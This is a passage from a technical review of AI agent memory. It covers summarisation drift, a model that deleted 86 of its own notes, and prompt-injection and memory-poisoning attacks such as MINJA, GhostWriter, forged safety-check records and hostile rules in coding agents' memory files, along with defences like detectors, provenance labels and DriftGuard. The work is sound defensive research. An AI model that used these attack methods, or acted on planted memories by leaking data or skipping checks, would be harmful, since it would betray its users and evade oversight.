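use error = 1 − A₃

If the three accuracies were 60%, 75% and 98%, for example, poor search would account for 15 percentage points of error, poor writing for 23 and poor use of good evidence for 2. Zhu and colleagues treat the result as a guide to which stage needs repair and do not claim that it measures exactly how much error each stage causes.

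In one test question, a user's budget app works with ZephyrBank, and another person's finance app works with StarlingBank. Asked which bank the user's app works with, six of seven systems answered StarlingBank. Three of the six answered correctly when given a perfect search. The other three did so only when given the original conversation, because their stored memories no longer connected the right bank to the right app. One of these three, Mem0, had stored a sentence saying that "it" works with StarlingBank without recording what "it" was.

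GPT-6 Luna answered at least 97% of questions correctly when given the original passages, so nearly all the errors arose in writing to memory or searching it. These were direct questions, which are easier than real work. Accuracy fell when the researchers asked the agent to draft an email to the user's nutritionist instead of asking who the nutritionist was.

### Eighty-six notes in one update

GPT-4o mini maintained one of the AgingBench notebooks under a standing instruction to add what might be useful later, rewrite notes that had changed and delete what was no longer true. In the update after session 24, the model deleted 86 notes and left 5, although there was no attacker or injected text.

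Zhu and colleagues tracked one stored fact through the episode, that the user was loyal to a cosmetics brand called VelvetEssence. By session 8, well before the purge, the model had recorded the brand as a shop, and from session 12 the agent named a neighbour's favourite brand instead. The correct name was still in the notebook, so a person could have found and fixed the note. After the purge the name was gone, and the system kept no transcripts from which to restore it.

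The notebook then filled up again and held 126 notes by session 50, so its size would have looked normal to anyone who checked. The agent now named a third brand, which belonged to the user's old college roommate.

This was benign mass deletion, like the mistyped expiry rule. A cap of 20 deletions an hour, set with the supplier's PDF in mind, would have stopped 66 of the 86 deletions. The case comes from one notebook under an older model, so it shows that such a purge can happen but not how often.

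### Dates, certainty and unsupported detail

A fact can also stay in the store but change its meaning. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) tracked two details that summaries often distort, an event's timing and its status (planned, uncertain or already under way). In one conversation from their data, a woman hopes to set up a sports academy and, separately, has a supportive circle of friends. In the stored memory, she is building the academy with her friends' support. In the project assistant, the same kind of error would turn "if the audit slips we could manage the 21st" into a launch on the 21st.

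They counted these changes over repeated rounds of rewriting by two models.

| Model and detail | First extraction | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, timing | 8.4% changed | 69.7% changed |
| Gemma, status | 15.8% changed | 78.1% changed |
| Qwen, timing | 7.0% changed | 91.1% changed |
| Qwen, status | 12.0% changed | 92.6% changed |

If the loss rate was constant across the four rounds, Gemma would have spoiled about 24% of the remaining correct timings in each round and Qwen about 44%, both far above the assumed 2%. But Liu and Zhao caution that the set of memories differed between rounds and that the settings also varied. The figures therefore describe what happened in their pipeline and do not isolate the effect of rewriting.

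Rewriting notes can also add material. *BioMem* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied A-MEM, a system that links related notes and revises older ones as new ones arrive. A language model compared each note with the record it came from and flagged anything the record did not support. In a task of predicting opioid overdoses from hospital data, the share of notes with unsupported content rose from 12% when A-MEM first wrote them to 44% at the end. In a task about drug knowledge, it rose from 16% to 35%. The share stayed below 2% throughout two other hospital tasks, predicting deaths and predicting readmissions.

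The near-zero results matter as much as the 44%, because they show that repeated revision does not always corrupt a store. Within the overdose task, about 10% of notes that A-MEM never revised had unsupported content, against 80% of those it revised five times or more. Revision may not be the cause, because the notes revised most often may also be the hardest to summarise. Some of the unsupported content may be true of a different patient rather than invented, since A-MEM draws on neighbouring notes when it revises one, but that is almost as bad in a medical record. A few notes went from unsupported back to supported, whereas the survival formula assumes that errors are permanent.

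### Wrong memories and missing ones

Liu and Zhao also tested the effect of damaged memory by giving three models a fixed context in which a single memory was correct, distorted or absent. A distorted memory raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points on questions whose answer the distortion changed. A missing memory raised it by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that only that memory could answer.

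The increases are large because the researchers chose questions that depended on the memory. The two sets of questions also differ, so the numbers do not show that losing a memory is worse than distorting it. But the two failures probably look different to a user. Before running the test, Liu and Zhao required each model to recognise a missing record as missing at least 80% of the time. An assistant with no launch date would usually report that it was missing, and the developer would look it up, whereas an assistant with the wrong date would book the testers for the wrong week.

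In AgingBench, the agent with the purged notebook sometimes admitted that it did not know the user's favourite brand, but once the notebook contained other people's favourites again, it named one of those. In adversarial deletion, an attacker who deletes only the current launch date and leaves last year's in place may get the assistant to act on the old date, whereas people will notice the gap if the attacker empties the whole store.

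### Accurate memories that still do damage

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies a different failure from those described so far, in which the agent applies a true memory where it does not belong. In one scenario, the memory store records that a user likes to skim novels. When the user asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue, it sets the validation mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

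They wrote 105 such scenarios and ran them on eight models. With irrelevant preferences in memory, 38% to 83% of the critical settings changed for the worse, depending on the model. With neutral personal memories, such as mundane details of the user's life, 5% to 12% did.

These are worst-case results, because the researchers revised each scenario up to four times to make the effect on GPT-5.2 as strong as possible. They don't measure how often ordinary users meet the problem. Shared wording accounted for part of the effect. When the researchers swapped preferences between scenarios so that they no longer shared the tool's vocabulary, the excess over neutral memories fell from 43 to 18 points for GPT-5.4, but only from 74 to 63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Real tools have the same weakness. A scan of 6,062 public tools flagged 10% as having susceptible settings, and in follow-up tests the researchers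 could induce the error in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 others.

The memory about novels would pass a check against the source, because the user did say it. But consolidation can make the problem worse. Dabas and colleagues found that memory systems often dropped the personal context when they stored a preference, so that a remark about novels became a general liking for speed. This is drift, and a check against the original record would expose it. Restoring the context does not solve the problem, though, because the models also made mistakes when they saw the full memory, including the reference to novels.

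The defences tested were only partly successful. For GPT-5.4, an instruction to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, compared with 7% when the memories were neutral. A separate filter removed every irrelevant preference from the original scenarios, but on 50 harder cases it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. In one of these cases, the agent had to infer from a user's interest in Peter Singer's ethics that the user would want vegetarian meals.

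Reusing accurate experience may also make an agent less safe. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, cite work by Weixiang Zhao and colleagues in which agents that reused experience from harmless tasks behaved unsafely more often. A record that a shortcut worked last time can be accurate, but its provenance will not show whether the agent should take the shortcut again. Agents therefore need limits on what they may do with stored content, as well as controls on the content itself.

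### How test histories differ from real ones

Drift may be slower in practice than in these tests. In the main AgingBench histories, each value that is not fixed changes 24 times in 50 sessions, because the researchers packed the competing content of 200 sessions into those 50. Few teams move a launch date that often. The histories also include no one who notices a wrong answer and corrects it. A real developer who sees the assistant book testers for the wrong week will probably speak up, and the agent can store the correction.

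Other features of these experiments make drift look slower than it would be in real use. Planted facts are names and numbers with one right answer, whereas a real project contains half-decisions and exceptions that are harder to summarise. A 50-session history may also take only hours to run, so it cannot reproduce a year in which clients, software and staff change while the memory stays the same.

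The tests are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often facts will be lost. If two systems process the same history and one loses far more facts, the difference is informative even if neither rate would hold in an office. Zhu and colleagues say the missing evidence is records from deployed agents.

### Keeping the original records

Raw records performed well in most of the direct comparisons. On ARC-AGI Stream, GPT-5.4 scored 76.6% with raw records of past puzzles and 43.2% with lessons that it continually rewrote. When the model could choose between the two, it filled its allowance of raw records and wrote few lessons. Disabling lessons did not reduce accuracy, but keeping only the lessons reduced it to the level of an agent with no memory. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 54% of the time without a memory, 90% with raw logs in its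 context and between 58% and 79% with three systems that turn the logs into lessons.

Logs do not always do better. On AppWorld, which tests everyday tasks across several apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 74% with one lesson-writing system and at most 70% with logs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that any system for distilling lessons should at least outperform the logs it distils.

Skipping the rewriting also saves money during storage. In *Beyond Memory Construction*, Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured how much text four memory systems pass through a language model to store a 100,000-token conversation, and found totals of 2 to 21 times the conversation's length. Their system, Threader, keeps the conversation unchanged and uses a small, cheap model to mark topic changes. It beat the strongest of seven alternatives by 3% to 7%, depending on the test and the model that answered the questions.

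The extra work then happens when the agent reads its memory. One option is to put the whole history into the context window. Li and colleagues did this with 325 questions about medical conversations, and the rate of perfect answers was 10 percentage points higher than with A-MEM and 39 points higher than with a simple search over the stored text. But the history keeps growing. The longer AgingBench histories contain 444,000 tokens in 200 sessions, so an assistant with one such session a day would accumulate about 810,000 tokens in a year, and the model would have to read them all for every question. Some models also make poor use of a long history. Given a full 50-session history, GPT-6 Luna correctly answered 94% of the questions about planted facts, while GPT-4o mini correctly answered 8%.

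The other option is to search the records, which reintroduces interference and outdated values. In AgingBench, searching the raw conversation lost no facts but gave an old value for more than half of the details that had changed. Some questions are hard to answer from raw records even when the model can see the entire history. When a value had changed 30 times, GPT-6 Luna gave the current value 83% of the time but the correct number of versions only 6% of the time. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping derived values such as this count in a structured form that the system updates as it goes. For the project assistant, that could be a launch-date field with a list of past values, stored alongside the transcripts.

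In ARC-AGI Stream, the model can delete its raw records. This is acceptable if the only threat is benign drift, but not if an attacker might manipulate the model.

### Changing how and when the agent rewrites

Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need some form of consolidation, since raw histories cannot grow forever, so they tested which part of consolidation causes the damage. They gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order, under different rules about what an update could do.

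| What each update may do | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons only, with earlier lessons in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons only, with earlier lessons hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call in-place rewriting the most damaging single step, but barring it recovered only 6.8 of the 33.4 points that separate constant rewriting from raw records. Hiding the earlier lessons, so that the model wrote each new one from fresh evidence alone, recovered another 20, which suggests that the damage comes more broadly from basing lessons on earlier ones. The practical rule is to derive each lesson from records, as theory recommended for summaries. Even then, 6.6 points were missing, because some information disappears the first time a model summarises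 anything.

Letting the model delete lessons as well as add them raised its score by 14 points over adding alone. A sound model can evidently remove some of its own bad lessons, and a team that banned deletion to guard against the supplier's PDF would lose that benefit. A soft delete should provide both the benefit and the protection, because it removes the lesson from the model's context, where the harm occurs, but keeps a stored copy.

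There is less evidence on when to consolidate. The perfect one-pass score on the 19 puzzles favours waiting until there is plenty of material and consolidating it all at once. A second experiment compared forcing the model to consolidate at every step with letting it decide when to do so. Over 400 steps, the model with the choice generally solved more puzzles, mainly because it seldom consolidated. Both results are evidence against updating lessons after every task, but neither shows whether the project assistant should consolidate weekly or monthly. While the agent waits, raw records also pile up and it goes without any general lesson they might support.

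Lessons also deteriorated faster when one update mixed different kinds of task, and consolidating each kind separately gave better results. The project assistant should therefore probably summarise build instructions and client preferences in separate passes.

### Linking memories to their evidence

An agent that has both lessons and raw records can use the lessons for speed and check the records when in doubt. Lee and colleagues tested this with WikiTrace, a system that links each lesson to a summary of the task it came from and to the full log. The agent is instructed to follow the link when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed attempt, and again whenever an action fails. In one ALFWorld example, a stored rule wrongly stated that a lamp task ends once the object is beside the lit lamp, and the log behind the rule contradicted it.

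The comparison group had the same lessons without the logs. Across eight sets of tasks, the links raised average performance from 87.0% to 90.2%. The share of tasks that the agent could solve without a memory but failed with one, which Lee and colleagues call regression, fell from 6.5% to 4.5%. The average cost per task was 17% higher.

As a further control, the researchers ran the agent again with no memory, and it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved before. Failures on previously solved tasks are therefore common even without any fault in the memory, which is another reason to treat the fall from 100% on 19 puzzles with care.

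WikiTrace's advantage may not come entirely from reading the logs. In runs where the agent opened no logs, it still outperformed the comparison group by 0.6 to 12.4 points on the text-based tests. It also reported using fewer lessons in those runs, so the instructions may have made it more selective. The advantage was largest, at 17.3 points, when the agent looked up a specific fact after a failed action, which is the clearest sign that the logs themselves help.

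WikiTrace builds its memory once, before the test, and never revises it. The experiment therefore shows that evidence helps an agent cope with lessons that were wrong from the start. It does not show that links prevent errors from building up over months of rewriting. The agent also sees every lesson at the beginning of each task, so the prompt gets longer as the memory grows. The agent can read the logs but does not have permission to change them, a restriction that would also be useful under other threats.

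A system could also use the evidence earlier, to reject a bad memory before it enters the store, as SSGM's write gate is meant to do. Liu and Zhao examined 400 memories written by two existing systems. The passages that the systems cited did not sufficiently support 42.5% of the memories in one dataset and 51% in the other. A wider search of the earlier conversation found support for about 60% of these memories. A strict citation check would therefore reject many true memories because the systems had recorded their sources poorly.

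Seeing more of the conversation helped the checkers keep good memories but did not reliably stop bad ones. Three models, each using three methods of checking, accepted between 59% and 90% of the unsupported memories. Part of the difficulty was that an unsupported memory can link statements that are individually true. If a conversation mentions both an audit and a launch on 21 March, a checker may accept a memory that the audit delayed the launch, although nobody said so.

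Asking for more thorough checks made two models reject most correct memories. Liu and Zhao had the models verify each correct memory along with four other true statements. Qwen still accepted 98% of the memories, but Llama's acceptance rate fell from 97% to 36%, and Gemma's from 93% to 3%. A team that adds a write gate would need to measure how many correct memories the gate rejects as well as how many false ones it accepts, and repeat the measurement whenever the checking model changes.

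## Experiments on manipulating a model into changing its memory

The supplier's PDF contains an instruction to delete the project assistant's memories. Most experiments on manipulated models test memory poisoning instead, but some of their results also apply to deletion.

### The access an attacker needs

Early attacks on agent memory required the attacker to insert records directly. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that requires only asking the agent questions. The agents they attacked store each question with the reasoning used to answer it, and retrieve similar records as examples for new questions.

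In the medical version, the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a hint connecting the two patients, which the agent repeats in its reasoning and stores. The attacker then asks again with shorter and shorter hints, and the stored examples make up for the missing words. By the last round the hint is gone, and the stored question looks like any other about patient A.

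The MINJA attack got malicious records into the memory store 98.2% of the time and produced the intended reasoning 76.8% of the time across three kinds of agent. The attack depends on users sharing one memory store. If each user has a separate store, the attacker must first get into the victim's account.

Later query-only attacks work under tighter limits. *InjecMEM* (2026) limits the attacker to a single message, although it first gives them full access to the agent's underlying model. *MemPoison* (2026) targets agents that save only selected content and reword it, so the attacker's text has to survive the rewording.

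An attacker who puts text in a document or web page, like the supplier, only needs a user's agent to read it. Writing directly to the memory store requires the most access. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), an attacker with that access adds false records that make a safety check look complete, so the agent skips it.

### Four write channels

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, studied attackers who control only outside content. They identified four channels through which such content can enter a memory store:

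- **Explicit instruction.** The text includes a request to save something, and the agent saves it as given.
- **System prompt.** The agent has a standing instruction to save useful information, and the model decides what qualifies. A false statement can get in this way without any instruction attached.
- **Compaction.** When the context window fills up or a session ends, the model summarises the session into memory. Repeating a claim makes it look important enough to keep.
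- **Experience to procedure.** After finishing a task, the agent turns its steps into a reusable skill, including any step that an attacker slipped in.

Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases covering six kinds of attack. In each case, the agent performs a task that involves hostile content. A language model then checks whether the attacker's message is in the agent's memory. If it is, the researchers start a second session with a related request and check whether the agent acts on the planted entry. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B.

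Each cell below gives the end-to-end success rate, which is the share of attacks that the agent stored multiplied by the share of stored entries that it later acted on.

| Attack | Channel | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to save | Explicit instruction | 18% × 44% = 8% | 43% × 86% = 37% |
| Instruction that takes effect when the user agrees to something | Explicit instruction | 68% × 14% = 9% | 76% × 93% = 70% |
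| Repeated claim | Compaction | 45% × 11% = 5% | 85% × 70% = 59% |
| False fact | System prompt | 8% × 6% = 0.5% | 65% × 42% = 27% |
| False record of a past success | System prompt | 32% × 12% = 4% | 73% × 35% = 26% |
| Extra step in a reusable skill | Experience to procedure | Not supported | 58% × 62% = 36% |

Dash and colleagues report an average attack success rate of about 50%, but that figure counts only successful writes to memory. The average end-to-end success rates are about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. The choice of measure can also change which attack looks worst. OpenClaw stored the delayed instruction almost four times as often as the direct one, yet the two were about equally likely to affect its behaviour.

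HERMES saves information more readily and compacts its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also loads stored memories into every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves them only if it calls a search tool. The results come from one model, and for email, Slack and web tasks the researchers supplied the hostile text in a block labelled as external data. An agent that fetches its own email might behave differently.

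### From a stored entry to a harmful action

A planted entry does harm only if the agent stores it, retrieves it and acts on it:

P(harm) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the three stages separately. They hid instructions in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents to try to make six models store false memories about the user. They used one model to write the hidden text and to revise it after a second model criticised the failed attempts. The resulting template worked with many documents and many false memories.

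When GPT-5.5 controlled its own memory tool, the revised attack got it to store 99.8% of false memories about preferences and behaviour, compared with 4.2% for a simpler attack that used a fake user review. A simple attack's low success rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe.

False memories meant to cause actions, such as running a tool, were harder to plant. GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%. But when the researchers put such a memory directly into Claude's context and gave it a related task, it acted on the memory 60% of the time. Claude's end-to-end rate can't exceed 6.5%, because an attack fails if the memory isn't stored. The 60% rate on its own would therefore greatly overstate the risk from documents, but it is still relevant because a false memory could get in by another route.

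Across the models, end-to-end success on related requests ranged from 3% to 66% for actions and from 41% to 74% for conversational behaviour. It never exceeded 5% on unrelated requests, partly because the memory system rarely retrieved the false entry.

Pulipaka and colleagues also retried some of their successful attacks on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 of 25 worked on each. This shows that the attacks transfer to real products, but it does not give a general success rate because they had chosen attacks that already worked.

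A high write rate may also reflect the memory system more than the model. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested GhostWriter, an attack that arrives by email or calendar invitation. They ran 16 scenarios against five memory systems and four models, after each agent had built up memories from a simulated working week. About 98% of the attacks entered memory, and the average activation rate was about 60%. But these agents process every incoming message into memory automatically, so the attacker did not have to persuade a model to save anything. Two systems, Mem0 and ExpeL, sometimes lost the hostile content because they transform messages before storing them.

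A low activation rate can be equally misleading. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) planted a rule that copied outgoing email to an attacker, and later asked the agent to draft a status update. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked nothing in 40 runs each. But they also sent almost no email, because the user had asked only for a draft, so this test mostly measured whether they sent email at all. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send it, they leaked it in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs respectively.

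### Coding agents and their memory files

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, load instruction files at the start of each session and can edit them. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) first tried to make the agents overwrite these files by showing them hostile outside content. The attempts did not easily succeed, even though the test workspace told the agents to save anything useful without asking. This suggests that the agents resist such manipulation, but the work was preliminary and the researchers give no success rate.

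In the main experiment, agents were given ordinary tasks with hostile rules planted directly in their memory files. This is a realistic starting point because developers often copy ready-made instruction files from public repositories. The table shows how often the agent followed the planted rule in ten trials.

| Model | Expose a private key | Install a vulnerable package | Recommend a credit card |
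|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The stronger models refused to expose the key but usually installed the package, which looked like routine setup. Each rule was in a different file, so the columns do not show which goal is inherently easiest. GPT-5.2 scored zero for the package only because it left the installation to the user. It still accepted the instruction and moved it into the most trusted file in the workspace.

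A model can refuse to follow a planted rule and still leave it in memory. In sequences of three sessions that repeated the same attack, Claude Opus 4.7 followed the planted rules in 27% of tests but left them in place in 97% of sequences. It often warned the user and offered to delete the rule. If the user ignored the warning and switched to a weaker model, that model would read the same file.

However, an attacker with direct access to a memory file may still fail to change the agent's behavior. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) wrote files that encouraged agents to leave out security checks. They tested two coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and OpenCode with two open-weight models, on 36 programming tasks. The share of secure solutions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. Planted content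 can redirect an agent, but how often it does depends on the attacker's goal and the model.

### What the experiments leave out about deletion

None of these attack studies measured how often an attacker can make an agent delete legitimate memories. Pulipaka and colleagues write a memory update as

M′ = M ∪ W

where M is the old store and W the new entries. A store that follows this formula can only grow. A 2024 demonstration against ChatGPT showed that injected text could delete memories, but one demonstration does not provide a success rate. Other tests may exist, but these studies give no figure for the supplier's PDF.

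Several of the experiments came close to deletion without measuring it:

- **Overwriting.** In one GhostWriter attack, an email falsely reports that a colleague's address has changed. Some memory systems merge new facts into old entries or replace them, so the true address could disappear. Torres and colleagues measured whether the agent used the false address but did not report whether the true one survived.
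- **Forced compaction.** Dash and colleagues note that an attacker can choose the length of a document so that it triggers compaction. They checked whether the attacker's claim entered memory, but not which legitimate facts the summary dropped. The drift experiments found heavy losses from repeated summarising, so an attacker might be able to speed up those losses.
- **Eviction.** Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, included an agent that discards its oldest text when its context window fills up. An attacker could exploit this by sending long messages, but the researchers followed only the planted entry.

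Deletion at a user's request is a different problem. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, found that facts often remain in chat histories or appear in later replies after a user asks an assistant to forget them.

Ohrimenko's solution records which earlier messages the model saw when it wrote each reply, and deletes every reply that depended on the unwanted message, directly or through other replies. This is sound for a genuine request, but an attacker who could trigger it could remove much of the history with one command to delete an early message. Ohrimenko limits the spread by giving the model only the most relevant messages, so fewer replies depend on any one of them. This protects usefulness after a genuine deletion and might also limit the damage from an attack.

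### Which poisoning results carry over

The closest evidence on deletion comes from agents that control memory through a tool. An attacker has to make the model treat text in a document as a reason to call that tool, whether to save a false preference or delete a true one. The 99.8% write rate shows that this can succeed almost every time. But mass deletion could succeed much less often, because a request to erase a year of work looks more suspicious than a request to save a preference, and models stored fewer false memories when those memories called for actions.

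GhostWriter's 98% result is much weaker evidence about deletion, because its agents routinely saved every message, and few agents delete something whenever an email arrives. An agent with a standing instruction to remove outdated notes would be more exposed, because a document could get notes deleted by falsely describing them as outdated, without containing any command. This would be the deletion counterpart of MPBench's false facts, which succeeded far more often on HERMES than on OpenClaw.

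The later stages of poisoning do not apply. Deletion does its damage as soon as the command runs:

P(deletion) = P(model requests it) × P(system allows it, if requested)

The attacker does not need the user to return with a related question, so the low success rates on unrelated requests don't show that the assistant is safe from this attack. The second factor does help the defender, because an assistant without permission to delete or overwrite memories can't carry out the attack, even if the PDF completely deceives the model.

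People are also more likely to notice an empty memory store than a planted fact, though a small, selective deletion could stay hidden just as long.

An attacker might also make a genuine rule look malicious so that the agent deletes it. Gadgil and colleagues did not test this, but some models in their study removed planted rules on their own initiative, and GPT-5.2 removed the key-stealing rule in all ten repeated sequences. Although that was the right decision, it shows that an agent may edit trusted memory when it suspects an attack.

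A proper test of adversarial deletion would give agents a working delete tool and a store of legitimate memories, then count how many entries they delete before anyone intervenes. It would also need honest requests to clean up old notes, because otherwise an agent that refuses every deletion would get a perfect score.

### Screening content

Content screening is meant to detect hostile text before the agent acts on it. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors on MPBench's attacks and on harmless examples.

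| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless content flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 53% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 45% |
| PromptArmor | 68% | 1% |

When attacks are rare, even a 1% false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than caught attacks. If one document in a thousand is hostile, PromptArmor would raise about 15 false alarms for each attack it caught, and CommandSans would raise more than 800. Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its catch rate from 38% to 48%, but it also raised its false-positive rate from 0.3% to 5%.

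The detectors mostly catch attacks worded as commands. PromptArmor caught 84% of attacks with obvious signs, such as an instruction to remember something, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information. When Torres and colleagues used the same method with a different model, it caught 85% of forcefully worded GhostWriter attacks and 6% of politely worded ones. The supplier's explicit instruction to clear the memory should therefore be among the easier attacks to catch, while a false report that the project has ended would be harder.

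A screen also has to check the content that contains the attack. Leong tested two filters that examined the user's message, but the agent fetched the hostile document later, so neither filter checked it. Small classifiers that examined the document failed to flag it, but three frontier models recognised it as hostile.

Warnings in the system prompt are easy to add but unreliable. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to refine a warning against saving memories from outside content. With the warning in place, Kimi K2.6 stored 6% of false memories about behaviour, but 65% when the attacker could adapt the hidden text to the warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none in either test. The warning rarely stopped the models from saving memories when users asked directly.

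### Restricting what the agent may write

Other defences limit what can enter memory without trying to recognise an attack. Das and colleagues tested several on an email assistant. A single hostile email planted an instruction to send the user's private information to the attacker when a sensitive topic came up. The researchers let the attacker revise the email to get past each defence, then ran 100 harmless sessions before raising the topic. They also measured how well the assistant performed seven types of ordinary task. These results are for Gemini 3.1 Pro with search over past conversations.

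| Defence | Attack success | Average success on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% |
| Save only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% |
| Save nothing after reading untrusted content | 5% | 71% |
| Limit each entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% |
| Label untrusted content and block outgoing email | 0% | 71% |

Both defences that averaged 71% made at least one type of task impossible, such as replying to an email using information from the inbox. The assistant also could not recall most of its own earlier suggestions when it saved only the user's messages. These failures could be severe for a project assistant, whose useful facts often come from clients' documents.

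The last defence tracks provenance by labelling anything the agent reads from an untrusted source. The label passes to memories written afterwards and to any session that retrieves them, and a labelled session can't send email. Das and colleagues prove that this stops their two-session attack. The proof assumes that labels follow the content everywhere, so the defence fails if the agent can copy untrusted content into an unlabelled memory.

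A memory service could use the same labels to block deletions, much as Biba's looser model would, while the assistant still answered questions and sent email. This should disrupt less work than blocking email, because few tasks involve both reading a supplier's document and deleting project notes in the same session. Das and colleagues did not test this.

Leong's most effective defence also removed an ability from the agent. Taking away the tool that reads stored facts reduced attack success to zero for eight of nine models. Some models tested separately found the original hostile document again and followed that instead. Taking away the delete tool would be harder to get around, but only if the agent could not overwrite entries or reach the files with another command.

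### Ranking memories by source

Provenance can also contribute to a score without deciding the outcome alone. Torres and colleagues built a set of defences called AM-Sentry, in which a language model rates each proposed memory. The intermediate version calculates two scores:

usefulness = 0.6 × future utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The system saves a memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. The origin score is 1 for the user's own statements and 0.2 for an untrusted email. The type score is 1 for an instruction and 0 for a fact. An instruction in an untrusted email therefore has a vulnerability of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the system rejects it.

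A false launch date in the same email has a vulnerability of 0 × 0.8 = 0, because facts score 0 however unreliable their source is. A date that the model rates as essential has a usefulness of at least 0.6 even with no trust, so the system saves it. This helps explain why the intermediate version still let in at least 70% of politely worded attacks with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A stricter version uses a seven-item checklist, rejects anything that looks like it could redirect the agent, and has a second model check whether the first was deceived. It let in an average of 15% of attacks with three of the models but 77% with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Torres and colleagues then added a second screen that checks memories when the agent retrieves them. The attacks' end-to-end success rate fell below 12% for those three models and to 20% for Llama.

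The defence had little effect on ordinary tasks for the larger models, although Llama rejected many legitimate memories even under the simplest policy. However, the attackers did not know about the defence, and Pulipaka and colleagues' results with Kimi show that this can make a large difference. Another limitation is that AM-Sentry examines proposed and retrieved memories, so it has nothing to score in a bare delete command.

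### DriftGuard and causal attribution

*DriftGuard* looks for the retrieved memory that changes the agent's behavior. Looking suspicious is not enough to identify it, because a suspicious-looking memory can have no effect and a routine-looking one can cause the agent to redirect a payment. *DriftGuard* counts poisoning as "memory drift", so its results are not evidence about benign drift.

The most direct way to find the cause is to run the task twice from the same point, once with the memory intact and once with its suspected harmful content removed. The researchers did this during training. For each memory, they recorded whether the removal changed the next action, stopped an attack, prevented a policy violation or allowed the task to succeed. They ran each comparison three times and took the majority result. A smaller model then learned to predict these effects, so the working system doesn't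 need to rerun every task.

With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, DriftGuard caught 67% of harmful memories in tests based on MINJA and 55% on MPBench, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones. Only about 4% of the MPBench memories were harmful, so out of 1,000 such memories, DriftGuard would flag about 23 harmful and 96 harmless ones.

False alarms do less harm than they would if DriftGuard blocked the whole task, because a second model rewrites each flagged memory to remove the harmful part before the agent sees it. In one set of tests against dormant planted memories, this reduced attack success from 77% to 3% and raised task success from 12% to 56%. Those tests used thresholds chosen for each benchmark, and the results do not include the corresponding false-positive rate. Like other rewriting, this could also remove a detail the agent needs.

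DriftGuard added about 1.5 seconds per task. It evaluates one memory at a time, so it may miss an attack that combines two entries. It also cannot detect adversarial deletion, because it can score only the memories that the agent retrieves.

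## Experiments on compromised agents and shared memory

The harm a compromised agent can do to a memory store depends on which part of the agent is hostile. An intruder might hold the project assistant's access key, a plugin that files its meeting notes might become malicious, or the model itself might pursue an aim the team would reject.

| | Intruder with the agent's key | Hostile plugin | Model with unwanted aims |
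|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Everything the key opens | Whatever its own permissions cover | Whatever the harness loads or its tools return |
| Alter | Anything the key can write, from any machine | Often limited to adding entries | Only what its tools allow |
| Delete | Old versions too, if the key covers them | Nothing, unless it has delete permission | Whatever the session's tools can delete |
| Forge | Entries in the agent's name | Entries labelled as the agent's own | Nothing needed, since its entries really are the agent's |

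The damage from a stolen key follows from the key's permissions, so there is little for an experiment to measure. Compromised plugins and models are harder to assess, because an uncompromised model may later read what they wrote and act on it.

### Forged records and execution receipts

In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, the attacker can add entries to the memory store but cannot change the model, watch it work or read what it wrote earlier. An attacker could get this write access through a compromised plugin, a shared store or a job at the company. The attacker plants false records of completed safety checks, then adds more records that cite them.

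The attack succeeded in all 50 trials on a medical-records agent with each of three models. With GPT-4o mini, it succeeded in 52% of trials on a question-answering agent and 48% on a shopping agent. Those two agents could also use search results or product listings to decide, whereas the medical agent had little besides its memory. A project assistant deciding whether old notes are safe to delete could be in the same position if its memory contains a forged record of someone archiving them.

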